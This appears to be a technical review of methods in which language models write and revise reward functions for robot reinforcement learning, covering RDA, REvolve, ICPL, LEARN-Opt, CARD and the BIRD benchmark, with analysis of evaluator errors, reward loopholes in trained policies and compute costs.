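The search lasts five rounds, with four programs per round for tabletop robot arms and eight for humanoids.

Lee and colleagues describe an attempt in which the humanoid leaned its upper body on the box and pushed with its torso. GPT-5 gave the hand-placement subtask a score of 0.5, and the seven scores averaged 0.64. GPT-5 then reworded that subtask to require both palms flat on the box throughout the push.

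An earlier program reduced the reward for pushing speed when the hands were far from the box, but it rewarded progress towards the target however the box got there. The revision accordingly multiplies both rewards by the contact score of the worse-placed hand. If the left hand scores 0.8 and the right 0.1, the robot gets only a tenth of each reward.

RDA's policies reached full success on this task within the first two rounds, but their rating for following the instruction was then only 0.30 out of 1. The success rate alone would not have shown that further revision was needed. By the fifth round the rating had risen to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

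### Faults the visual diagnosis can miss

GPT-5 is prompted to use the component values as well as the frames when it scores a subtask, so a badly written component can mislead it. In the revised program, the "contact" component measures how close a hand is to a single point at the centre of the box's rear face, with a score of roughly $e^{-5d}$ for a hand $d$ metres away. A robot with both palms flat on the box, 40 centimetres apart, scores only about 0.36. In its analysis of the leaning robot, GPT-5 cited values of up to 0.53 as a sign of weak contact. The frames did show the robot leaning, but a robot that was pushing properly could produce the same values. The central point is also only 40 centimetres above the floor, so the component rewards a tall humanoid for crouching, which lowers its score for standing upright.

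The attempt ended with the box almost on the target and the robot pressed against it until time ran out. GPT-5 noted that the success flag never came on, but suggested only that the box was slightly out of place. The first program that Lee and colleagues print for this task offers a likelier explanation. Success gives a bonus of 8 and ends the attempt. A robot that holds the box still 12 centimetres from the target earns about 0.24 per step from three components alone. With the discount factor of 0.98 used in training, that is worth up to

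$$\frac{0.24}{1-0.98} = 12$$

so stopping just short pays better than succeeding. The analysis names different components from those in the printed program, so it may describe another candidate, but any program with a similar balance of rewards would have this fault.

GPT-5 did identify such a cause in another example, where a robot arm had to plug in a charger. The arm hovered in front of the socket and, in GPT-5's diagnosis, the reward levelled off there, leaving little incentive for the final push. The policy scored 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 on the five subtasks, averaging 0.7 even though it never plugged in the charger. A clumsy policy that scored 0.5 on the first four subtasks and completed the last would average only 0.6, and RDA would discard it.

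### RDA's scores and its unchecked judge

The experiments cover twelve tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four from HumanoidBench, with three random seeds each. Eureka had the same language model, instructions and training budget as RDA. A separate model, GPT-4.1, rated how well videos of the final policies followed the instruction. Lee and colleagues converted the ratings to a score from 0 to 1, which they call alignment.

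| Reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The tabletop instructions are the benchmark's own task descriptions, which mostly state the goal, so a policy has fewer ways to succeed while disobeying them. RDA was the only method to solve the charger task, where its success rate was 100% in a separate test. If its rate was also 100% in the main comparison and Eureka's was near zero, Eureka must have succeeded slightly more often than RDA on the other eleven tasks.

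The humanoid results depend heavily on GPT-4.1's ratings. Each task's alignment comes from only 15 videos, each rated four times. Repeating a rating reduces random variation but doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. To reduce bias, Lee and colleagues chose a different model from the one inside the loop, but they report no comparison with people's ratings.

RDA's alignment scores seem high given its success rates. Under the rating guide, only attempts that achieve the goal should get a 4 or 5 out of 5. RDA's final policies succeeded every time on the box task, so the averages imply a success rate of only about 23% on the other three humanoid tasks. Yet their average alignment was about 0.71, equivalent to a rating between 3 and 4. GPT-4.1's ratings may be too high, or the success flags may be stricter than the videos suggest.

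The scale is also unclear. Lee and colleagues say they divided ratings of 1 to 5 by 5, which cannot give less than 0.2, but they report 0.08 for the human-written reward on the box task. Subtracting 1 and then dividing by 4 would allow such a score. Both formulas would rank the methods in the same order.

To find out which parts of RDA mattered, the researchers added them to Eureka one at a time. These are averages over the charger and box tasks:

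| System | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| With warm starts | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| With visual analysis as well | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Full RDA, with subtasks | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Visual analysis made by far the largest difference. It also supplies the scores that RDA uses to choose a program, so part of the gain may come from better selection rather than better advice to the language model. Splitting the instruction into subtasks barely changed alignment but raised success, which Lee and colleagues attribute to clearer guidance for the last stage of inserting the charger. Two tasks are too few to show how often subtasks help. On a basketball task, RDA's rewards for catching the ball discouraged the robot from learning to throw it.

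### REvolve: Elo ratings from people's choices

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas et al., 2025) uses people as the evaluators. Its three tasks are driving a simulated car, making a humanoid run and opening a door with a robot hand. GPT-4 Turbo writes 16 reward programs in each of seven generations. It makes a new program by changing one component of an old one or by combining components from two. REvolve keeps programs in several groups and accepts a new one if it scores at least as well as its group's average, whereas Eureka continues only from the best program.

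After each generation, ten people each compare 20 pairs of video clips lasting 30 to 40 seconds. They choose the better clip or call a tie, and tick boxes for aspects of the behaviour that are good or need work. A template turns the ticks into text for GPT-4's next prompt. A full search of seven generations takes $10 \times 20 \times 7 = 1{,}400$ judgements.

Elo ratings, originally developed for chess, turn the choices into scores. Every policy starts at 1,500. If policies $A$ and $B$ have ratings $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the expected result for $A$ is

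$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\sigma_B - \sigma_A)/400}}$$

and after the comparison $A$'s rating changes by $32\,(f - E_A)$, where $f$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A policy rated 1,600 has an expected result of 0.64 against one rated 1,500. It gains 11.5 points if it wins and loses 20.5 if it loses. The curve is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model, on a scale where a difference of 1 in strength equals about 174 points.

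#### From a complaint to a component

In one example, evaluators liked a car's lane keeping and speed but not its steering. The program already rewarded smooth steering with $e^{-x}$ (omitting a scaling constant), where $x$ is the recent variation in steering divided by a fixed allowance. GPT-4 changed this to $e^{-x^2}$, with the explanation that it would penalise erratic movements more and give the learner a sharper signal. The change does both for moderate variation. At three times the allowance, however, the new reward is almost zero and hardly changes when the steering improves a little, so a very erratic car would have less to learn from than before.

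People also cannot tell from watching a policy which parts of its reward program affect the reward. The highest-scoring driving program from REvolve has components for speed, lane position and smooth steering, and limits their total to between −1 and 1. When the car is within the target speed range and has not collided, the speed component alone exceeds 1.5, so the total is 1 regardless of where the car is in its lane or how roughly it steers. The policy drove well anyway, so people watching it had no reason to complain about the two inactive components.

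#### People compared with an automatic score

In REvolve Auto, a hand-written score replaces the votes, and GPT-4 receives component statistics without human comments. The best running program from REvolve produced an average speed of 5.67, compared with 4.71 for REvolve Auto, and the best driving program scored 0.84, compared with 0.81. Human guidance therefore led to better results even on the measures that REvolve Auto optimised directly. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the automatic feedback for running contained too little detail. In REvolve, GPT-4 received comments as well as component statistics. The experiments used only two random seeds and do not separate the effect of the comments from that of the votes.

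A new group of people then compared the best policies from each method:

| Method | Driving | Running | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve Auto | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka Auto | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

REvolve's 72-point lead over its automatic version at running corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons between the two. A single result between equally rated policies moves them 32 points apart, so one more comparison could erase the human driver's 11-point lead over REvolve or REvolve's 29-point lead over Eureka at running.

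Hand-written scores can be similar even when driving performance differs greatly. New policies trained in heavier traffic with REvolve's reward scored 0.68 there, and a human driver scored 0.75, but the policies lasted an average of 135 steps while the human completed all 1,000.

### ICPL: 49 comparisons in the prompt

ICPL (In-Context Preference Learning) needs far fewer judgements. In each of five rounds, a language model writes six reward programs, PPO trains a policy with each, and a person picks the best and worst from videos of the six policies. The language model then receives the two programs behind those picks and their component values, along with a record of how earlier winners developed during training and how each winner differed from the previous one. ICPL does not train a separate model of the person's preferences.

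*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) counts the evaluator's effort in pairwise comparisons. Each round takes five comparisons to find the best of six videos and four to find the worst of the remaining five. Five rounds therefore take 45 comparisons, and choosing the best of the five winners takes four more, for a total of 49.

In the main tests, the person was simulated by using the task's own score to pick the best and worst programs. On seven of the nine tasks, ICPL outperformed three older methods that learn a neural reward from preferences, even when those methods had 15,000 comparisons. All the methods did equally well on the other two. But 30 programs written without any feedback also beat the older methods on those seven tasks, so much of ICPL's advantage comes from GPT-4's ability to write rewards without feedback.

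Comparing ICPL with those 30 unguided programs is a better test of the preferences. Yu and colleagues did this for both simulated and real evaluators, with five volunteers who had no experience of the tasks:

| Task | No feedback | Simulated evaluator | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter (closer to 0 is better) | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Ant | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
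| Robot hand (Shadow) | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Robot hand (Allegro) | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

With real people as evaluators, ICPL achieved about two-thirds of the gain it made with the simulated evaluator on the Ant, a third on the Shadow hand, a fifth on the Allegro hand and less than a tenth on the humanoid. This is some of the most direct evidence that evaluator errors lead to worse policies, but it is rough because each score is the best of five runs, results varied widely, and the researchers used GPT-4 with the simulated evaluator but GPT-4o with people. Scores with real people were higher than scores without feedback on all five tasks, though Yu and colleagues count only three as improvements.

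A simple calculation shows how quickly mistakes can affect the search. Suppose a person goes through six videos in random order, always keeping the better of two, and makes the right choice with probability $q$. The best video survives the round with probability

$$\frac{q + q^2 + q^3 + q^4 + 2q^5}{6}$$

which is 71% if $q$ is 0.9 and only 50% if it is 0.8. Most mistakes would probably be between similar videos, where choosing the second best does little harm. REvolve can average out more errors, with 200 judgements per generation, while ICPL makes nine comparisons per round.

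Some behaviour is also hard to judge from video. Yu and colleagues left out a task where a robot dog follows random commands, because people could not tell from the videos whether it was obeying.

Human evaluators were more useful for making a humanoid jump like a person, a task with no established score. The robot usually raised one leg and pushed off with the other, which would pass a test of whether it left the ground. In the first round, a volunteer preferred a robot that tried to use both legs but failed to take off over one that jumped this way. Later policies bent both legs and jumped. Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred the final jump to the best one from 180 programs written without feedback. This is a clear preference, but all 20 compared the same two videos.

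### Metrics written by the language model

LEARN-Opt, the system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, evaluates trained policies with code written by a language model, without using people or a ready-made score during the search. The model reads a description of the task, chooses what to measure and writes code to compute it from recorded states and actions. For a running robot, the code might measure average forward speed. The model does this three times to produce three analysers. Each analyser ranks the trained policies, and LEARN-Opt selects the candidate with the most votes. Once written, the analysers can score any number of attempts without further calls to the language model.

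The paper compares LEARN-Opt with Eureka on five robot tasks, running each search ten times with a small model, GPT-4.1 nano. Eureka could use human-defined metrics throughout the search, while LEARN-Opt's results were scored on them only at the end. The best LEARN-Opt rewards beat the environment's original reward on three tasks, and overall they were comparable to Eureka's or better. On average, however, both systems' rewards did worse than the original on all five tasks.

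A user would therefore need to run several searches and pick the best result. The experiments used human-defined metrics to pick it, so the comparison does not show that LEARN-Opt's own metrics would have chosen the same reward. Three analysers written by one model may also contain the same error about the task, as R*'s critics might.

### The trainings behind the judgements

These searches still take a lot of computation, even with better evaluators. The table lists the number of policies each system trains in one search. The computing times are for A100 GPUs, and those for REvolve assume seven full generations.

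| System | Judgements | Policies trained | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDA, tabletop tasks | 60 attempts analysed by GPT-5 | 20 | 20–40 |
| RDA, humanoid tasks | 120 attempts analysed by GPT-5 | 40 | 240–360 |
| REvolve, driving | 1,400 choices by people | 112 | About 5,600 |
| ICPL | 49 comparisons by a person | 30 | Under 24 |

For REvolve's driving task, each generation takes about 50 hours on 16 GPUs, while watching 200 pairs of clips takes people about four hours in total, or about two hours if they watch both clips in a pair at once. ICPL's volunteers had to wait several hours between rounds for new policies.

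RDA's results do not show that a detailed diagnosis reduces the number of candidates a search needs. When Lee and colleagues allowed only one candidate per round on the charger and box tasks, average success fell from 100% to 20%. With two candidates, it was 51%. Eureka, with its full number of candidates and no visual analysis, reached 50%. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* later compared RDA and REvolve with methods that use fewer resources.

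## BIRD: published methods compared under equal conditions

The teams behind these systems chose their own tasks, learning algorithms and language models, and set up the rival methods themselves. Lee and colleagues ran a matched comparison of RDA with Eureka, but it covers only those two systems. In October 2026, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic released BIRD (Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design), which runs many of the systems side by side. Their paper, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, reports that a few simple choices helped consistently, while component statistics and warm starts, which several earlier systems rely on, showed no clear benefit.

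### One loop with many settings

BIRD expresses every method as a configuration of one loop that writes rewards, trains policies, evaluates them and selects what to revise. A settings file records each design choice, such as the number of candidates per round, the feedback given to the language model, and whether policies begin from random weights. Researchers can then change one setting while keeping the others fixed.

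BIRD's software includes 14 published methods, but the main comparison covers only six: Eureka, REvolve, R*, CARD, RDA and the newer RF-Agent. ROSKA, LaRes and the Gran Turismo system are not ranked. The researchers list this partial coverage as a limitation.

In RF-Agent, reward programs form a tree in which each program's children are revisions of it. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, choose the next program to revise by starting at the top and repeatedly moving to the child with the highest value of

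$$\hat{Q} + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N_{\text{child}}}} + v\right)$$

Here $\hat{Q}$ is the score of the child and its descendants, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. $N$ counts visits, and $v$ comes from the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy. Suppose the search has visited a parent ten times, child A has a $\hat{Q}$ of 1 and six visits, and child B has a $\hat{Q}$ of 0.6 and one visit. Leaving out $v$, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 gives A about 1.45 and B about 1.70, so the search tries B. A $\lambda$ of 0.1 gives A about 1.09 and B about 0.82, so the search tries A. RF-Agent lowers $\lambda$ over the search, so it explores early and concentrates on the best branches later.

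The six methods ran on 21 tasks from four collections:

| Collection | Tasks | Searches per method and task | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 10 | 10 | Share of attempts in which the success flag comes on |
| Gym MuJoCo | 5 | 10 | Distance travelled, time balanced or distance to a target, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best method averages 1 |
| Assistax | 4 | 5 | Share of steps with the tool at its target and a contact condition met |
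| HumanoidBench | 2 | 5 | Forward speed as a share of 1 metre per second; for crawling, also the share of steps inside a tunnel |

Gym MuJoCo is a set of simple control tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong et al., 2025) simulates a robot arm that helps a person with limited movement, for example by feeding them or scratching an itch.

Claude Opus 5 writes all the reward functions. Within each collection, every method trains its policies with the same algorithm, settings and number of steps. A standard search tries eight candidates in each of five rounds, with one million steps per training run (20 million on Assistax).

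Equal conditions mean that most methods no longer run as their inventors intended. These are the numbers of policies each one trains per search:

| Method | As published | In BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 80 | 40 |
| R* | 80 | 40 |
| RF-Agent | 88 | 40 |
| REvolve | 112 | 40 |
| RDA (tabletop tasks) | 20 | 40 |
| CARD | Up to 3 | 4 |

RDA therefore has twice its usual budget on robot-arm tasks, while REvolve has about a third of its usual budget. BIRD also runs REvolve without its human judges, and it reduces REvolve's thirteen separate groups of programs to three because eight new candidates could not fill thirteen groups.

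Eureka, R*, RF-Agent and REvolve rank their candidates by the success flag on Meta-World and by the return under the reference reward elsewhere. On Meta-World, they therefore select candidates using the same score that is used to compare the methods. RDA has to rely on a vision-language model, which receives twenty frames from each of three attempts.

### The ranking

Bhamidipaty and colleagues combined the results with a Bradley–Terry model. REvolve ranked highest of the six published methods. Two recipes the researchers assembled themselves, ERA-S and ERA-U, ranked first and second overall.

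REvolve outperformed Eureka in BIRD, as Hazra and colleagues had also found, but here it did so without human votes. RF-Agent ranked below REvolve, although Gao and colleagues report that it beat earlier methods, including Eureka and REvolve, across 17 tasks. Those tasks came from other collections, and BIRD cut RF-Agent's search from eleven rounds to five. A tree search has little history to draw on in only five rounds, so RF-Agent's lower rank may reflect the short search more than a general weakness of tree search.

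The order of the methods also changes from task to task, which a single ranking doesn't show. Every method reached the maximum on one task, balancing a pendulum. On the other 20, ERA-S had the highest average on nine, ERA-U on three, and the two tied on one. Published methods led on the remaining seven: RDA, REvolve and RF-Agent on two each, and Eureka on one. A designer with one task in mind could reasonably prefer any of these methods.

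Bhamidipaty and colleagues did not vary the language model that writes the rewards or the one that judges behaviour, so the methods might rank differently with other models. They add that the benchmarks are public, so some task information may have leaked into the models' training data. All the tasks involve robot control.

### CARD at a tenth of the steps

BIRD reports CARD's results on the 15 Meta-World and MuJoCo tasks. CARD writes one program per round and trained four policies per search, for about 4 million steps instead of 40 million. Its scores were worse than the other methods', but Bhamidipaty and colleagues found the loss smaller than expected from a tenfold cut in training steps. They take this as a sign of diminishing returns from adding candidates to each round.

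Easy tasks may partly explain why the method that trains fewer policies looks nearly as good on average. A separate budget test in BIRD shows that a better search can improve results only slightly on most of the Meta-World tasks. Training 36 extra policies adds nothing on a task that almost any sensible reward solves, so including many such tasks in the average narrows the gap between the methods. The loss on the hardest tasks is more useful for deciding whether to train fewer policies.

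CARD reduces training by trying one candidate at a time, not by checking programs against stored trajectories. Going from eight candidates to one cuts training by a factor of eight, and training in only four of the five rounds accounts for the rest of the reduction. Results on the MuJoCo tasks confirm this. The check passes every program there because it needs Meta-World's success flag to sort trajectories, yet CARD still trained four policies.

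It is still unknown whether the check improves the final policy. CARD is one of the baselines in BIRD's ablation study, but none of the 30 design choices listed there turns the check on or off.

Sun and colleagues report that when the language model received preference feedback on the door-unlocking task, it added a large reward for completing the task, and the success rate rose considerably. But a large enough completion bonus can satisfy a ranking check regardless of what the rest of the program does, so the answer is uncertain.

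BIRD does contain evidence about a similar check. While developing ERA-U, the researchers used recordings of Meta-World's scripted expert and tested whether each new program gave the expert more reward than a random policy. The test rejected none of about 600 programs. If the programs were independent, a true rejection rate above roughly 0.5% would be unlikely to produce that result, since

$$(1 - 0.005)^{600} \approx 0.05$$

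An expert policy is easy to tell apart from a random one. CARD compares successes and failures by policies that have at least partly learned the task. These are harder to tell apart, so its check may reject more programs. But a screening check saves little when the language model rarely writes a program that fails it.

CARD may also lose some performance because it returns the program it holds at the end, even if an earlier one trained a better policy. The other published methods return the best program from the whole search or archive. When Sun and colleagues allowed a third revision, performance improved on two difficult tasks, unlocking a door and sweeping an object into a hole, but dropped considerably on two others. Since CARD already has the success rate of every policy it trains, keeping the best program would need no extra training.

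Bhamidipaty and colleagues say they did not study computational efficiency. CARD's result is a by-product of how it works, and nobody tuned the other five methods to run on a small budget.

### Thirty design choices

To find out which parts of these systems matter, the researchers tested 30 design choices, adding each one to every baseline (Eureka, RDA and CARD) where it could have an effect. The test covered nine tasks, six from Meta-World and three from MuJoCo, with five searches per combination. Some choices change two or three settings together, so their effects can't be attributed to a single setting.

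Scores on different tasks have different scales, so the researchers measure each effect with Glass's $\Delta$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{mean score with the choice} - \text{mean score without it}}{\text{standard deviation of the baseline scores on that task}}$$

They then average the effects over baselines and tasks, and calculate a 95% interval from the variation between tasks.

In an invented example, a choice raises success from 0.40 to 0.50 on a task where the baseline scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, so the effect is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5. On an easier task, the choice raises success from 0.94 to 0.96 and the standard deviation is 0.02, so the effect is 1. The gain of 2 percentage points therefore counts twice as much as the gain of 10. A pooled effect shows how consistently a choice improves on ordinary variation, but it is a poor guide to how many more attempts will succeed.

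Four choices clearly helped:

- **Best own-reward checkpoint.** Training pauses up to 20 times to evaluate the policy. The search judges each candidate by the saved policy with the highest return under that candidate's own reward, instead of the policy at the end of training.
- **Summarised feedback.** The language model receives a summary of the evaluation.
- **Task-success fitness.** The search ranks candidates by whether their policies complete the task.
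- **Four-turn history.** The prompt contains the last four turns of the search.

The first of these takes little compute and needs no success flag. If a policy opens a drawer in 90% of attempts after 700,000 steps and then gets worse, the search can still judge the reward program by the earlier, better policy, provided the return peaked at the same time. The method would fail if a faulty reward let the robot collect points without doing the task, because the return would then be highest when the robot exploited the fault most.

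Ranking by task success requires a reliable signal that the robot has done the task, so it cannot help a designer whose task has no such signal. Its benefit is direct evidence that a good evaluator is valuable.

If none of the 30 choices had any effect, an average of $30 \times 0.025 = 0.75$ would appear to help by chance at 95% intervals. Four appeared to help, so some of the effects are probably real, although any one of them could be luck.

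#### Component statistics and warm starts

Feedback on individual reward components showed no clear benefit. When Ma and colleagues removed Eureka's component statistics in 2023, the average score fell by 28.6%, but they used GPT-4 and different robots. Claude Opus 5 may instead find a fault by reading the code and the success rate. RDA and CARD also receive descriptions of individual attempts, which could make the component values redundant.

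General advice on writing rewards, another of the 30 choices, was not among the four that helped. In MiniGrid, a fixed list of common failures produced most of the gain from Wang and colleagues' full prompt. The two results are compatible because that list named faults they had already seen in generated rewards for those environments, while BIRD's tips are general.

Warm starts from the best earlier policy also showed no clear benefit, but they may still save computation. Every policy trained for the same number of steps, so a warm start could reach the same score in half the steps without scoring higher at the end. BIRD tested only full copies of the policy, not ROSKA's blends of old and random weights, which did better than full copies on all three robots where Huang and colleagues compared them.

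None of these results rules out an effect, because nine tasks give wide intervals and at least some of the tasks were too easy to show a gain. The researchers say the nine include all four Meta-World tasks on which the baselines had room to improve, but elsewhere they name drawer opening as one of those four, and it is not among the nine.

### Many candidates or many rounds

A search with a fixed number of training runs can use them for many candidates per round or for many rounds of revision. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared these options by running Eureka on the ten Meta-World tasks and dividing the same total number of candidates into rounds in different ways. With 16 candidates, the extremes are one round of 16, which uses no feedback, and 16 rounds of one candidate each.

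The arrangement made little difference on seven of the ten tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), the single round of 16 did worst and more rounds did better. Feedback therefore helps on some tasks that the language model cannot reliably solve with a first draft. Pushing an object showed the opposite trend, but the difference was no larger than the variation between searches.

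The advantage disappeared in longer searches. With 80 candidates, a single round without feedback scored about the same as ten rounds of eight, even on the three hardest tasks. Five rounds of 16 was the weakest arrangement. On those three tasks, the single round beat it by 4 percentage points and the ten rounds by 5, but both differences are small enough to be chance.

Some arithmetic shows how a large number of drafts can replace feedback. Suppose one draft in ten works. The chance that at least one works is

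$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 81\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1 - 0.9^{80} \approx 99.98\%$$

for 16 and 80 independent drafts. With 16 there is still something for a good diagnosis to add, while with 80 there is almost nothing. Ma and colleagues found in 2023 that two rounds of Eureka beat one round of 32, but GPT-4's first drafts may have succeeded less often.

At least on these tasks, feedback therefore reduces the number of trainings needed but does not achieve results that blind sampling cannot. Feedback also takes longer when enough machines are available, because ten rounds of revision have to run one after another, while eighty independent candidates can train simultaneously.

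The researchers also varied the number of candidates from round to round, with one schedule shrinking from 40 to 5 and another doing the reverse. The two schedules' results differed by about 1 percentage point, and both were within 2 points of the results from ten equal rounds and from the single large round.

Each figure is the best success rate that any candidate reached at any checkpoint in the search. Taking the best of many noisy measurements exaggerates how good the winner is, so a policy trained afresh under the winning reward would probably score lower. The comparison between arrangements is still fair because each has the same number of candidates.

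### ERA-U and ERA-S

The two top-ranked recipes came from a short search over the settings. The researchers started with RDA and tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks, using the visual judge to rank the candidates within each search. They compared the configurations by task success and used their own judgement to decide which changes to keep.

The result, ERA-U, keeps RDA's visual judge, warm starts and four-turn history. It evaluates each candidate at the checkpoint that scored highest under the candidate's own reward. The language model also describes the intent of a reward before writing the code, an idea taken from RF-Agent. ERA-S has the same search settings, but ranks candidates with the success flag or the reference reward instead of the visual judge.

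Comparing ERA-S with ERA-U isolates the effect of the evaluator unusually well. ERA-S, which had the more accurate signal, produced better policies on nine tasks, and ERA-U did on three. But ERA-U ranked above all the published methods, including four that had the more accurate signal, so a better procedure can make up for a less accurate evaluator on these benchmarks.

The development runs also contain some of BIRD's most useful evidence about saving steps. Many stopped a policy's training early, based on its return under its own reward. The table gives the percentage-point difference in success rate from RDA, which normally uses 40 million steps. "Expert data" means the search used the recordings of the scripted expert.

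| Configuration | Steps (millions) | Difference from RDA | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert data, early stopping | 10.7 | +13 | +2 to +23 |
| Expert data, no early stopping | 24.8 | 0 | −12 to +16 |
| Expert data, early stopping, stated intent | 11.4 | +13 | −1 to +25 |
| The same without expert data | 13.5 | +1 | −11 to +12 |
| ERA-U | 40.0 | +21 | +11 to +32 |

The fourth configuration matched RDA's average with about a third of the steps and no demonstrations. Early stopping cut the steps in the first two rows by more than half with no sign of worse results. The apparent 13-point gain is probably luck, because each of these two configurations had only three searches per task and a gentler stopping rule gave no gain.

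Expert data may also have helped, though the 12-point drop after its removal is well within the uncertainty. The check rejected nothing, so any benefit must have come from showing the judge and the language model how each program scored the expert's behaviour.

ERA-U's final gain came from three changes made together: selecting the checkpoint with the highest own reward, turning off early stopping, and running all 40 trainings. The comparison with RDA is fair because both use the same number of trainings, but it does not show how much of the improvement would remain with fewer.

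Choosing the best of 24 configurations tends to inflate the winner's results on the tasks used to choose it. The researchers therefore repeated the overall ranking without those four tasks, and then without all seven tasks they had used during development. ERA-S and ERA-U stayed first and second both times. They describe the search as deliberately small and do not claim that either recipe is the best possible method.

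### Distance from the reference reward

Bhamidipaty and colleagues also measured whether revision brings a reward closer to the hand-designed one. For Eureka, RDA, CARD and the Gran Turismo system, they calculated the EPIC distance between the hand-designed reward and the best program of each round. The measurements cover ten Meta-World and four MuJoCo tasks, with ten searches each and 1,024 transitions from a competent policy.

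On Meta-World, the first three methods had distances of about 0.2, and the Gran Turismo system about 0.3. Random rewards had a distance of 0.65. Inverting EPIC's formula gives the correlation between the two rewards after the removal of shaping:

$$\rho = 1 - 2D^2$$

A distance of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92, a distance of 0.3 to 0.82, and the random rewards' distance of 0.65 to about 0.16. On MuJoCo, the methods' distances were between 0.3 and 0.45. The language model's programs therefore had much in common with the reference reward, although the model had no access to that reward during the search.

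Revision generally did not bring the reward programs closer. Across 40 combinations of method and Meta-World task, the distance fell significantly between the first and last rounds in one case and rose in ten. The average increases were small, at most 0.06. On MuJoCo, the distance rose by 0.06 for Eureka and 0.08 for RDA, stayed level for the Gran Turismo system, and fell by 0.10 for CARD. CARD's change came mainly from two tasks on which its first programs were hardly closer than random rewards.

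The distance also did not predict which rewards produced better policies. Its rank correlation with the benchmark score was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo, though it reached −0.4 or +0.4 on individual tasks. Even a designer with a good reference reward could not have used this distance to choose which reward to train with.

The choice of transitions may be part of the reason. They come from a policy that already performs the task, so they only show how a reward behaves near success. An untrained robot spends most of its time in other states, and two programs that give similar rewards along the expert's path may guide the robot very differently before it reaches that path. A sample that included early attempts might predict training better, but BIRD does not test one.

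### Two people and a visual judge

The last part of the study tests whether a high benchmark score means that the robot behaved as intended. Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips of trained policies from 1 to 5 for how fully the robot completed the task. For most clips outside MuJoCo, they also rated how natural the behaviour was. They did not know which method had produced each clip. The table shows the rank correlation between their completion ratings and the benchmark's measure, with average values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

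| Collection | Clips | Average benchmark value | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Only two people gave ratings, and both knew the purpose of the study, which the researchers list as a limitation. On the clips that both rated, the two agreed fairly well on completion (correlation 0.83) but less well on naturalness (0.54).

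On Assistax, people rated policies higher than the benchmark did. The arm reached the person and held a plausible position, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching its target, and it could not show force. One high-scoring policy pressed the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, although the scratching task requires only 3, according to Hinckeldey and colleagues.

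*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the contact limits from a technical specification for robots that work beside people. The limits are 150 newtons for the upper arm and elbow and 160 newtons for the lower arm and wrist, so the policy exceeded them about twentyfold. Assistax simulates rigid bodies and prioritizes speed over realism, so a real robot might not produce the same force. The score is still flawed, because the simulated robot could press that hard and score highly. Assistax has optional rewards for staying within a person's preferred range of force and speed, and an evaluator that included them could detect the problem.

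On HumanoidBench, the disagreement went the other way. These clips were measured by the environment's own reward, which for walking favours upright posture and forward speed. Nine of the 67 clips earned more than 75% of the reward that counts as success, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether reinforcement learning was the cause, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned a comparable reward. The reward itself therefore allows such behaviour, and ranking candidates by it does not favour an ordinary walk.

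The study also tested Claude Opus 5 as a visual judge. For clips with low benchmark scores, its completion ratings were about as close to the scores as people's were, and for intermediate clips they were slightly closer. For high-scoring clips, its average error rose to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that error may be justified, since a high score can be wrong, but people's average error on comparable clips stayed near 0.23. RDA and ERA-U depend on this kind of judge, so their ranking signal gets weaker when they need to tell a good policy from a very good one.

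The judge also scored clips in which the camera view hid the relevant part of the task. People noticed this when they inspected the clips, and the researchers re-rendered the videos. They also found inaccurate task descriptions. A search that relied on the judge would have kept revising rewards based on those scores.
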